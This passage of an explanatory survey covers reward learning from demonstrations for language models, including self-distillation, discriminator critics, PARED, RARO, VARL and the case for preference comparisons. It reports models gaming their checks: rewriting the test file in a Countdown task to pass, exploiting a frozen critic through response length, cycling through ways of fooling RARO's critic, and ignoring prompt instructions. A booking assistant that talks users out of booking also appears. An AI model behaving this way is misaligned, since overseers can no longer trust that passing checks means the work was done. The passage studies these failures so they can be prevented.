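The log-ratio reward measures how much a demonstration or hint changes the probability of a token, but a learner needs a measure of how much the token changes the chance of a good result. If the expert's email opens with "Hi Maria" and the student wrote "Hello Maria", the teacher will probably give "Hello" a low reward, although Maria would be equally happy with either.

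Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, measured how far the two differ. They trained the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. For each of the model's solutions, another language model wrote one helpful hint and one plausible but wrong hint. A token's score was the difference between its log-probabilities under the two hints. The average token score was higher for a correct solution than for an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that read the same material and judged the solutions directly picked the better one about 94% of the time, so the material did contain the information needed to distinguish them.

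Training with these token scores made results worse. GRPO reached 64.2% when the reward was based only on the final answer, but only 24.2% to 33.9% across five ways of adding the token scores to that reward. The hints were comments on the model's attempts rather than expert demonstrations, so these results don't refute SDFT.

The score does work on multiple-choice biology questions in the same paper. Qwen3-8B's teacher was given the correct answer, and the score ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, depending on whether the model reasoned first. Self-distillation then raised accuracy by 27 to 28 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing whether the score separates good responses from bad ones before training on it. That is easy with an answer key, but for emails someone would first have to judge which responses are good, which the method was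 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fewer ways of being right

Even when the score does favour correct responses, it may favour some of them over others. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the policy that self-distillation would reach if the teacher stayed fixed at the original model π₀:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( E[log π₀(y | x, c) − log π₀(y | x)] / (1 + β) )

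Here E averages over demonstrations c, and β is the weight on an additional KL penalty. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reward takes the place of the log-ratio. Two equally correct responses then get the same boost, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. In self-distillation, the response that more closely resembles the demonstrations gets a bigger boost.

For example, suppose an assistant writes direct emails 60% of the time and friendly ones 40% of the time, and both are equally good. The demonstrations are samples of its own emails, and seeing an email in one style multiplies the assistant's odds of writing in that style by 9. With β = 0, the share of direct emails rises to 70%. If the updated model becomes the next teacher and supplies the next demonstrations, the share rises to 85% and then to 96%. With demonstrations from an expert who writes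 direct emails 60% of the time, the share would still rise, but more slowly, to 70%, 78% and 85%. SFT on the expert's emails would keep the share at 60%.

The researchers tested this by giving each model 16 attempts at each science question. The table shows how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of the 16 was.

| Model and method | One attempt | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
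| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation improved single answers, but extra attempts added much less because they tended to repeat the same approach. In a separate task with several valid routes through a graph, the trained models used few kinds of route, even when trained on varied demonstrations from another model.

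Shenfeld and colleagues found no such loss with SDFT, which beat both the original model and SFT by about the same margin however many attempts they allowed, up to 128. The results are compatible, since Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning, not SFT. The methods also measure the gap between student and teacher in opposite directions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues minimise the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which allows the student to drop responses to which the teacher still gives some probability. Shenfeld and colleagues use that version in their theory, but in practice they minimise the divergence of the teacher from the student, which penalises such omissions heavily. In the email example, this would raise the share of direct emails in the first round only from 60% to 62%.

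## Can a reward learned from demonstrations alone train a language model?

The log-ratio rewards in Dense-Path REINFORCE and SDFT come from the model's own probabilities. A developer can also train a separate critic to tell the expert's responses from the model's, and reward the model for responses the critic classifies as the expert's. GAIL did this for simulated robots, with a discriminator as the critic. The main difficulty with language models is that a critic can often identify the expert's writing without being able to tell good writing from bad.

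### Passing as the expert

The methods in this section share a loop:

1. The model writes responses to the prompts that the expert answered.
2. The critic trains on both sets of responses and learns to tell them apart.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write responses that the critic takes for the expert's.
4. The model writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

The last step matters because the model will exploit a critic that never changes. Suppose an expert writes long emails 40% of the time and short ones 60% of the time, while the model writes long ones only 20% of the time. If the critic sees equally many emails from each, its best estimate of the probability that an email came from the expert is

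D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_model)

where each p is how often that writer produces emails of this length. A long email scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67 and a short one scores 0.43, so the model rightly learns to write more long emails. But if the critic is frozen, a long email scores 0.67 however many the model writes, and the model gets the highest reward by writing nothing else. Retraining the critic on the model's latest emails changes the scores:

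| Share of the model's emails that are long | Score of a long email | Score of a short email |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.67 |

If the model overshoots and writes too few short emails, short emails score higher and training makes them more common again. When the model's share of short emails matches the share in the demonstrations, every email scores 0.5 and the reward no longer favors either length.

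The loop is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL. To find the reward r whose best policy, under a KL penalty of weight β, makes the demonstrations most probable, a learner follows the gradient

(1/β) · ( E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r] )

Here ∇r is the change in the critic's parameters that most increases a response's reward. Each step raises the rewards of the expert's responses and lowers those of the policy's, much like training a critic to tell them apart. The second average should be over responses from the best policy for the current reward, but most methods use the current policy's responses. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each response by exp(r)/π. But it also uses a reward for correct final answers, so it doesn't learn from demonstrations alone.

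SFT also makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, and does so directly. But the loop also lets a model learn to reason from demonstrations that contain only answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that a model can reach the same answer through a huge number of chains of reasoning, and that the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them. Computing that sum is impractical, but a critic needs only the answer.

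### Demonstrations as the preferred response

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary reward model as the critic. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each demonstration as preferred to the policy's response to the same prompt. The gradient for each pair points in the direction given above, but pairs that the reward model already separates well count for less. If the demonstration's reward is 3 higher than the response's, the pair has about a tenth of the weight of a pair with equal rewards. After each round of reward training, they improve the policy with reinforcement learning or an online form of DPO, then use it to generate new responses to pair with the demonstrations.

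SPIN trains on the same kind of pairs, but its only reward is the policy's log-ratio. Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on Mistral 7B, using the UltraChat dialogue dataset. The table shows each policy's MT-Bench score and how often each reward ranked the better of two responses first on RewardBench, a benchmark where guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Start | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | Separate reward model, round 1 | Separate reward model, round 2 |
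|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: MT-Bench | 5.37 | 6.16 | 3.29 | 6.33 | 6.60 |
| Reward: accuracy | 55.9% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

SPIN collapsed in its second round here, although a second round had helped in its original experiments, so the first-round scores are probably the fairer comparison. The policies are fairly close on those scores, but the separate reward model is far more accurate than SPIN's log-ratio.

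By the second round, the reward model's accuracy had risen from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning, but had fallen from 62% to 49% on safety, which is about chance. UltraChat presumably contains few harmful requests for an expert to refuse, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn that refusing can be the better response.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A GPT-4 model preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after the full method. The small model learned without any comparisons of its own, but the large model had learned from human comparisons through RLHF, so the demonstrations already reflected explicit preferences.

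### A reward with eight features

A neural reward model doesn't show which qualities it rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a discriminator small enough for a person to inspect. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of how far it draws on each of five topics, and its length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights in all. When it can distinguish the policy's responses from the expert's no better than chance, the policy matches the expert's averages on all 44 quantities, so PARED extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

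Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience has its own discriminator, but both discriminators train the same policy, which takes the intended audience as an input. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained version of Qwen 2.5 3B to the original, excluding ties.

| Method | Trained from the original model | Trained after SFT |
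|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, demonstrations preferred to the model's responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on SFT with the same demonstrations. Its lead over DPO is less certain because their margins of error overlap. The third row is an important check because two of PARED's features are another model's ratings of the response. After SFT, maximising those ratings directly made the policy worse, so the discriminator must have learned something from the demonstrations about how to use them.

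That check gave the opposite result when the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on the same demonstrations. The direct reward scored 75.9% after SFT, and PARED scored 61.8%. On different prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED scored higher without SFT (71.7%) than after it (66.6%), and both beat SFT alone (56.1%).

### The length shortcut

Wiliński and colleagues also ran PARED with a frozen discriminator, starting from the SFT model. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the discriminator's weights on length and squared length were positive for both audiences. During training, the model's responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480.

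By the end of training, the frozen discriminator scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen model response only 7.6% of the time, so it usually rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own. When the researchers refitted the discriminator during training, responses stayed near 648 tokens and demonstrations scored higher 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

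The table shows win rates against the original model with each kind of discriminator, with and without length as a feature.

| Features and starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| With length, from SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| With length, from the original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length, from SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length, from the original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a big difference only when length was a feature and the model started from SFT. Removing that feature was enough to solve most of the problem. It also raised the score of the policy trained without SFT from 72.1% to 84.6%, so the length feature seems to have hurt that policy more than the lack of SFT did.

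The shortcut was easy to find and remove because length was one of eight named features. Relying on these features also means the reward can't capture anything they leave out, such as whether the expert's advice was correct, unless the helpfulness rating happens to reflect it. The results also come from a single judge, which may favor certain styles and lengths.

### Learning quality instead of style

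A critic that takes the full text as input can learn to rely on a stock phrase. If the expert always writes "Hi Maria" and the model writes "Dear Maria", the critic can separate them perfectly by the greeting, without using the rest of the email. PARED's discriminator can't learn that GPT-5.1 favours a certain opening phrase, because its input doesn't include the words.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by changing the examples the critic has to separate. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. Because both groups contain text by both the expert and the model, recognising the writer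 no longer helps the critic much.

The critic gives each token a probability of belonging to a good solution, and the reward is the logarithm of the odds. Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring only the last token, every 15th token, and every token. Scoring only the last token usually worked best. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with last-token scoring and with SFT on the same demonstrations.

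| Model | School arithmetic: SFT / critic | Science and other subjects: SFT / critic | Medicine: SFT / critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.1 / 85.8 | 48.1 / 48.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 79.5 / 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 / 90.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

The gains are large in arithmetic and small or negative elsewhere. Scoring every token reduced Qwen 2.5's arithmetic score to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic misjudging individual tokens and so making the reward noisy.

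Token scores were more useful for finding mistakes than for training. The researchers inserted a single error, such as a wrong number, into correct arithmetic solutions. The reward fell most steeply within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. Using the critic to choose the best of 16 solutions also raised accuracy in 26 of 27 tests.

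Calling this learning from demonstrations alone is somewhat misleading, because checking whether two final answers agree amounts to using a verifiable reward, with the expert's answer as the answer key. The method therefore suits questions with a short, definite answer. Two good emails to Maria will almost never match word for word, so agreement with the expert's email couldn't be used to tell which of the model's emails were good.

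### Letting the critic compare and reason

In RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, a critic sees a question with the expert's answer and the model's, in no fixed order. It reasons about them at length, then chooses one or declares a tie, rather than checking the model's answer against the expert's. A single language model both answers the questions and acts as the critic, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once.

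The critic earns 1 for choosing the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is its best choice whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 if the critic chooses its answer and 0.6 for a tie. (For poems, the critic's reward for a tie is 0.5.)

Allowing ties matters most when the policy is doing well. If both answers are equally good and the critic has to choose one, the policy's reward is 0 or 1 at random, which gives it nothing to learn from. A tie can instead give it a reward of 0.6 every time. After about 150 steps of training on mathematics problems, the critic was calling a tie in around 70% of cases.

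The researchers tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen 2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 provided the expert solutions. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems, and the demonstrations were only the final answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

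| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems judged better than the original, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Model's own probability of the expert's answer as the reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

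RARO beats the best baseline without a verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown, RARO also taught the model to search by trying one combination after another and noting whether each result is too high or too low. SFT on the bare solutions did not teach this. Giving the RARO model more reasoning tokens raised its score to 61.3%, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7%.

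Training with a verifiable reward worked even better than RARO on both tasks that allow one, so RARO is mainly useful for tasks that don't, such as poetry. The evidence for poetry is weaker because it relies on GPT-5's judgments of the poems. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse than guessing at judging prose, though GPT-5 may be better. The policy's and critic's rewards also swung up and down during training on poetry. Using the trained critic to choose among 16 of the model's answers in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.5% to 68.4%, but the win rate for poems stayed at 25.0%.

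RARO also depends on training the critic on stored answers from earlier versions of the policy, which make up half of the critic's training examples. When the researchers removed these answers, the policy appeared to cycle through a few ways of fooling the critic, returning to each one after the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, and learning stopped.

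### Multiplying style by correctness

A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually wants the tests to pass and the rest of the code left alone. A verifiable reward covers only the first of these. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore combine it with a discriminator trained on human fixes. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

R = (1 if the output passes the check, 0 if not) × D

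where D is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the output. A failed fix earns nothing however human it looks, and a fix that passes earns more if it looks like a person's work. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass, because its score makes no difference to the others.

Because D is never negative, a fix that passes the tests never scores below the zero given for failing. GAIL-style methods often use the log-odds, log[D/(1 − D)], as the reward instead. A passing fix with a D of 0.2 would then score −1.39, so the model could increase its reward by writing code that doesn't work.

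On Python programs from coding competitions, VARL raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the verifiable reward alone gave similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions in its prompt not to.

For stories, a language model replaced the check by judging whether each story was better than a human one. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator's input was a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When it was given full stories instead, it relied on their length, and the model's stories kept alternating between long and short.

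The third experiment used a version of Countdown with a flawed check. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The training data contained solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated in this way. With the flawed check as the only reward, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test. With a KL penalty added, it still cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength the researchers tried. VARL raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time.

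The formula for D shows why the discriminator helps. Suppose half of the outputs that pass are cheats, and 10% of the demonstrations are cheats. A cheat then scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, and an honest solution scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. A cheat's score falls as the model cheats more often. During training, cheating briefly became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared. But by the same formula, the discriminator stops penalising cheats once they fall to 10% of passing outputs, so the 1% in the experiment is lower than the formula predicts. If most of the demonstrations had been cheats, the discriminator would have encouraged cheating.

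Multiplying the two scores also worked better here than adding them. With a sum, a cheating output that the discriminator detects still gets 1 for passing the test.

### Why did one critic teach correctness and not the other?

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone, so the models learned from demonstrations without a separate check on correctness. On bug fixing, the edits became small but accuracy did not improve. They explain that the size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, while the correctness of the code is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct code, its score would have worked as a check on correctness.

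RARO's critic had no check either, yet it greatly improved accuracy in arithmetic and mathematics. The difference can't be only that programs are harder to judge than sums, because the discriminator alone also failed to improve accuracy much on VARL's version of Countdown. The critics themselves differ in several ways:

| | RARO's critic | VARL's discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The expert's answer and the model's, side by side | One output at a time |
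| How it judges | Reasons in words, then decides | Gives a probability straight away |
| What it is asked (mathematics and code) | Which answer is correct | Whether a human or the model wrote this |
| If unsure | Can declare a tie | Gives a probability near 0.5 |

The critic's reasoning is probably important. In one of RARO's Countdown examples, the critic works out that one answer comes to 24 and the other to 87, and chooses the first. A discriminator that answers without reasoning would have to do that arithmetic in a single pass through the network, and it can often score well more easily by learning what the expert's solutions tend to look like.

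Cai and colleagues removed parts of RARO one at a time and retrained a 1.5B model on DeepMath. Full RARO scored 41.3% and SFT scored 35.7%. When the critic did not reason, its output was always a tie and the policy scored 35.9%. When the critic saw one answer at a time, the policy scored 36.9%. VARL's discriminator neither reasons nor compares answers, and removing either feature from RARO eliminated most of its gain over SFT. But removing the store of past answers lowered the score about as much, to 35.4%, and VARL has a similar store. These tests are therefore stronger evidence that RARO needs all its parts than that the two missing features explain VARL's result.

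The critic's prompt may matter too. RARO rewards the critic for identifying the expert's answer, but on these tasks it prompts the critic to pick the correct answer. The critic starts from a language model that can already check some mathematics, and since the expert is nearly always right, checking the answers is a good way to identify the expert's. Training then strengthens an ability the model already had. VARL's discriminator also starts from a language model, but nothing directs it towards correctness, and early in training the size of an edit is a much easier clue to use.

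Bug fixing may still be harder for any critic. A wrong one-line fix looks almost the same as a right one, and telling them apart can require working through the program on several inputs. Testing VARL's discriminator-only version on the same bugs, but with a critic that reasons and compares, would show how much of the difference comes from the critic and how much from the task.

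## Are explicit preference comparisons necessary for alignment?

RARO and VARL improved language models without having anyone compare two outputs. Whether alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people want or ought to want) needs comparisons at all depends on what counts as a comparison.

In the wide sense, every human choice is preference data, as in reward-rational choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, model a demonstrator as the best policy under a KL penalty. With two possible responses, β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both the same probability, their model becomes the Bradley-Terry rule, so a comparison is a demonstration with two options. If the reference policy instead writes a formal email four times as often as a friendly one, and the demonstrator's reward for the friendly one is higher by 1, the model predicts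 that the demonstrator writes the friendly one 40% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 73%. The 40% prediction is odd for a person, who has no reference policy to stay close to.

If any human choice counts as a preference, the claim that alignment needs preferences is nearly trivial, because even a unit test reflects somebody's choice of what to test. Under this broad definition, explicit comparisons have no special status, since they are one kind of choice among many.

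The narrow claim is that alignment needs annotators who look at two outputs and pick one. That is an empirical question.

### Why comparisons became standard

Explicit comparisons are prominent largely because of InstructGPT. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT to models of the same size trained only on demonstrations, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But InstructGPT added comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning all at once, so the result can't show which addition mattered.

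The general case for comparisons goes like this:

1. Judging an output is easier than producing one.
2. A model that learns from demonstrations can't become better than the people who gave them.
3. Demonstrations show what to do, but not how bad the alternatives are.
4. So a model trained without comparisons will be worse than one trained with them.

### Is judging easier than doing?

People often find it easier to judge responses than to write them, and Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more to collect than comparisons. But collecting comparisons saves nothing when users edit drafts anyway. Judging can also be hard. Annotators in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study found the responses too long and specialised to compare.

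Judging may also be easier for a neural network to learn, and there is better evidence for this version of the premise. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF, which trains a reward model first, usually works better in practice than DPO, which skips that step. The reward model adds no new information from people and may lose some of what the comparisons contained. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the policies and reward models can represent the same rewards.

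In one experiment, researchers trained the open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by an offline and an online route. Both routes used DPO, so only the training data differed. The offline route trained on human comparisons. In the online route, a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 25 new summaries for each post, and DPO then trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. The online route had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without new human data. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons.

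They found evidence against several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Extra samples make the policy easier to optimise | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's outputs |
| Offline training controls the distance from the reference policy less well | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
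| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar text, which still needs explaining |

Their own explanation is that the reward is often simpler than the policy. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every point. If a network can learn simple functions from less data, it can learn the reward first, and reinforcement learning can then be used to find the policy.

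If this is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, online training added about one point at most. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To predict this score perfectly, a reward model would need enough information to reproduce the human summary, so judging is no simpler than writing. Online training gave no improvement on this task.

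These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them. But all the experiments involved summaries, and the researchers say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

The explanation doesn't require the reward to come from comparisons. Swamy and colleagues say that the same argument applies to demonstrations and automatic checks, and RARO's gains over SFT are consistent with this. A separate reward seems to be what matters. They also prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss makes the same updates as SFT on average. SPIN's extra term lowers the probability of each of the model's own responses in proportion to how often the model writes it, so rescaling restores the original probabilities. The first premise is therefore a good reason to learn a reward, but a weak reason to pay annotators for comparisons.

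### Can a learner outdo its demonstrators?

SFT trains a model to imitate the demonstrators, including their mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle recover a goal that the demonstrators pursued clumsily and train a model to achieve it better. But most methods infer a reward under which the demonstrators did well, which gives the learner little incentive to surpass them. Consistent with this, the language models trained on demonstrations usually failed to beat the expert's summaries, published poems or human stories.

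Brown, Goo and colleagues overcame this limit in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They ranked a set of mediocre demonstrations from worst to best and trained a reward function to agree with the ranking. On Atari games and simulated robots, a policy trained on that reward function often did much better than the best demonstration.

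For example, suppose someone ranks three emails of 300, 200 and 100 words from worst to best. A reward that subtracts one point per hundred words explains the ranking. The best policy for that reward writes shorter emails than any demonstrator did. Without another constraint, it would write a blank email, because the ranking doesn't show how short is too short.

A ranking is a set of comparisons, but it needn't come from annotators. In a second paper that year, Brown and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the demonstrators, then added increasing amounts of noise to its actions. They ranked the resulting behaviour by assuming that more noise made it worse. A user's edit also ranks two texts without an annotator. The second premise therefore holds fairly well for unranked demonstrations, but a learner can get past the limit with any reliable evidence that one attempt is better than another.

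### Knowing what to avoid

The third premise is right about a perfect expert, whose behaviour doesn't show whether the alternative is slightly worse or disastrous. Methods for language models partly fill this gap by treating the model's own responses as worse than the demonstrations. But the model then learns to avoid only the mistakes it makes on the prompts in the dataset. This may be why the reward model trained on ordinary UltraChat dialogues got worse at judging safety. Adding harmful requests with good refusals to the dataset might help, and that doesn't require explicit comparisons.

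Comparisons also leave gaps, as an example from Zeng and colleagues shows. Suppose the reference policy writes a short email half the time, a medium one half the time and a long one never. Annotators always prefer the short email to the medium one, and the comparisons contain no information about the long one. A policy that writes the short email 10% of the time, the medium one never and the long one 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the short email's probability to the medium one's. Reinforcement learning with an exact KL penalty avoids this outcome, but only because the reference policy never writes long emails.

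### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

Comparing signals directly requires giving each one a fair test. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* did this in simulation, where the researchers knew the true reward. They used it, along with expert policies, to generate six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the simulated person provides | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour | To predict the score |
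| Comparison | The better of two stretches | To score the better one higher |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour | To score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a stretch | To score it above the original |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | To predict that average |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups | To score the better group higher |

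The researchers used about 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type and trained policies on the resulting rewards in ten environments. Six had simulated robots that walked, ran or swam, one had a robot arm, and three were driving tasks.

The two descriptive types of feedback generally did best, but demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. In every environment, at least one other type matched or beat comparisons. Some types matched the expert in three environments, but in others, such as the four-legged ant, every type fell well short of training on the true reward.

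The researchers also found that rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections tracked the true reward less closely than those learned from other types of feedback. Yet the demonstration reward trained a near-expert policy for a simulated humanoid, so a reward can be useful without closely matching the true one. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, rewards from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those from descriptions.

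These results count against the idea that comparisons are inherently the best signal. They don't show which signal is worth paying for, because the study used the same number of examples of each type and ignored what each would cost to collect. Descriptions would be especially hard to collect from real people, since the simulated person reported the true average reward of thousands of groups. The study involved no real people or language models.

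Averaging all six rewards worked as well as the best single type for a two-legged running robot, but no better than the average single type for a walking robot. Preliminary tests suggest that a well-chosen subset works better than all six.

### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Zeng and colleagues describe, combines the two signals in language models by training one reward on both. It maximises

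γ · E_demonstrations[log π_r(y | x)] + α · E_comparisons[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here π_r is the best policy for the reward r under a KL penalty, and γ and α set the weight on each kind of data. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary RLHF, and setting α = 0 gives inverse reinforcement learning. Replacing r with the log-ratio reward and training the policy directly gives the sum of the SFT and DPO losses. This sum worked best on edited summaries in Misra and colleagues' experiments.

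Zeng and colleagues tested AIHF on the same fine-tuned Mistral 7B that they had used to learn a reward from UltraChat demonstrations alone. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench. The average also includes a category of harder chat questions.

| Training data | Chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, two rounds | 80% | 49% | 88% | 69.8% |
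| Comparisons | 95% | 64% | 69% | 71.2% |
| Both (AIHF) | 94% | 64% | 77% | 72.6% |

The averages are close, but the two signals seem to have different strengths. Training on comparisons produced a reward model that was better at judging chat and safety, while training on demonstrations produced one that was better at judging reasoning. Adding demonstrations to the comparisons improved the reasoning score by almost 8 points and hardly changed the others. The first row isn't fully comparable to the rest because its reward model had a second round of training against an improved policy.

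The form of the reward mattered far more than the choice of data. A log-ratio reward from DPO, trained on the same comparisons, averaged only 51.2%. GPT-4, not human annotators, labelled these comparisons, which came from the UltraFeedback dataset.

### Signals that are neither comparisons nor behaviour

With verifiable rewards, a program scores each response, so nobody has to judge responses individually. Zeng and colleagues describe the reward used in one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A response earns 1 for following the required format and loses 1 otherwise. It also earns 2 for a correct answer, loses 1.5 for a wrong one, and loses 2 if the program can't find an answer. The two scores are added, so a correct response in the right format scores 3 and a wrong one in the right format scores −0.5.

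Rule-based rewards don't cover how a response reads. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on such rewards, tended to mix languages. DeepSeek therefore added later stages of supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training to R1 to improve its writing.

Developers can also write the standard down. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, they write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own responses to follow them. They then train the model on the revisions. A later stage relies on comparisons, but a model makes them using the principles. People still decide what counts as good, but they do so once, in general terms, rather than for each of thousands of pairs.

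### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that asking which kind of preference data to use overlooks a deeper problem. In outline, they argue that:

1. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and change with the situation, over time and under other people's influence.
2. Sometimes a person has no preference between two options, because the options serve values that the person can't weigh against each other.
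3. Some preferences are ones that an assistant shouldn't satisfy, such as an angry person's wish to hurt someone.
4. A fixed reward can't represent the first two facts, and satisfying preferences gives no reason to reject the third kind.
5. AI systems should therefore aim to meet standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and treat preferences only as evidence.

The second premise is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose someone can't choose between a blunt email and a kind but vague one. Fixing a typo in the blunt email would make them prefer it if they were indifferent, but not if they find honesty and kindness hard to compare. An annotator who must pick one email gives the same kind of label in both cases, and a reward model will learn either that one email is better or that they are equally good.

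The reward could depend on the context, so that each task has its own standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up rewards across contexts then has a reason to steer people towards easy ones. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments did something similar when it tried to talk users out of booking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving systems no preference between different sequences of contexts, but say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

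Pooling preferences across people causes further trouble. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each have a consistent ranking but disagree:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Funny email | Friendly email | Formal email |
| Ben | Formal email | Funny email | Friendly email |
| Chloe | Friendly email | Formal email | Funny email |

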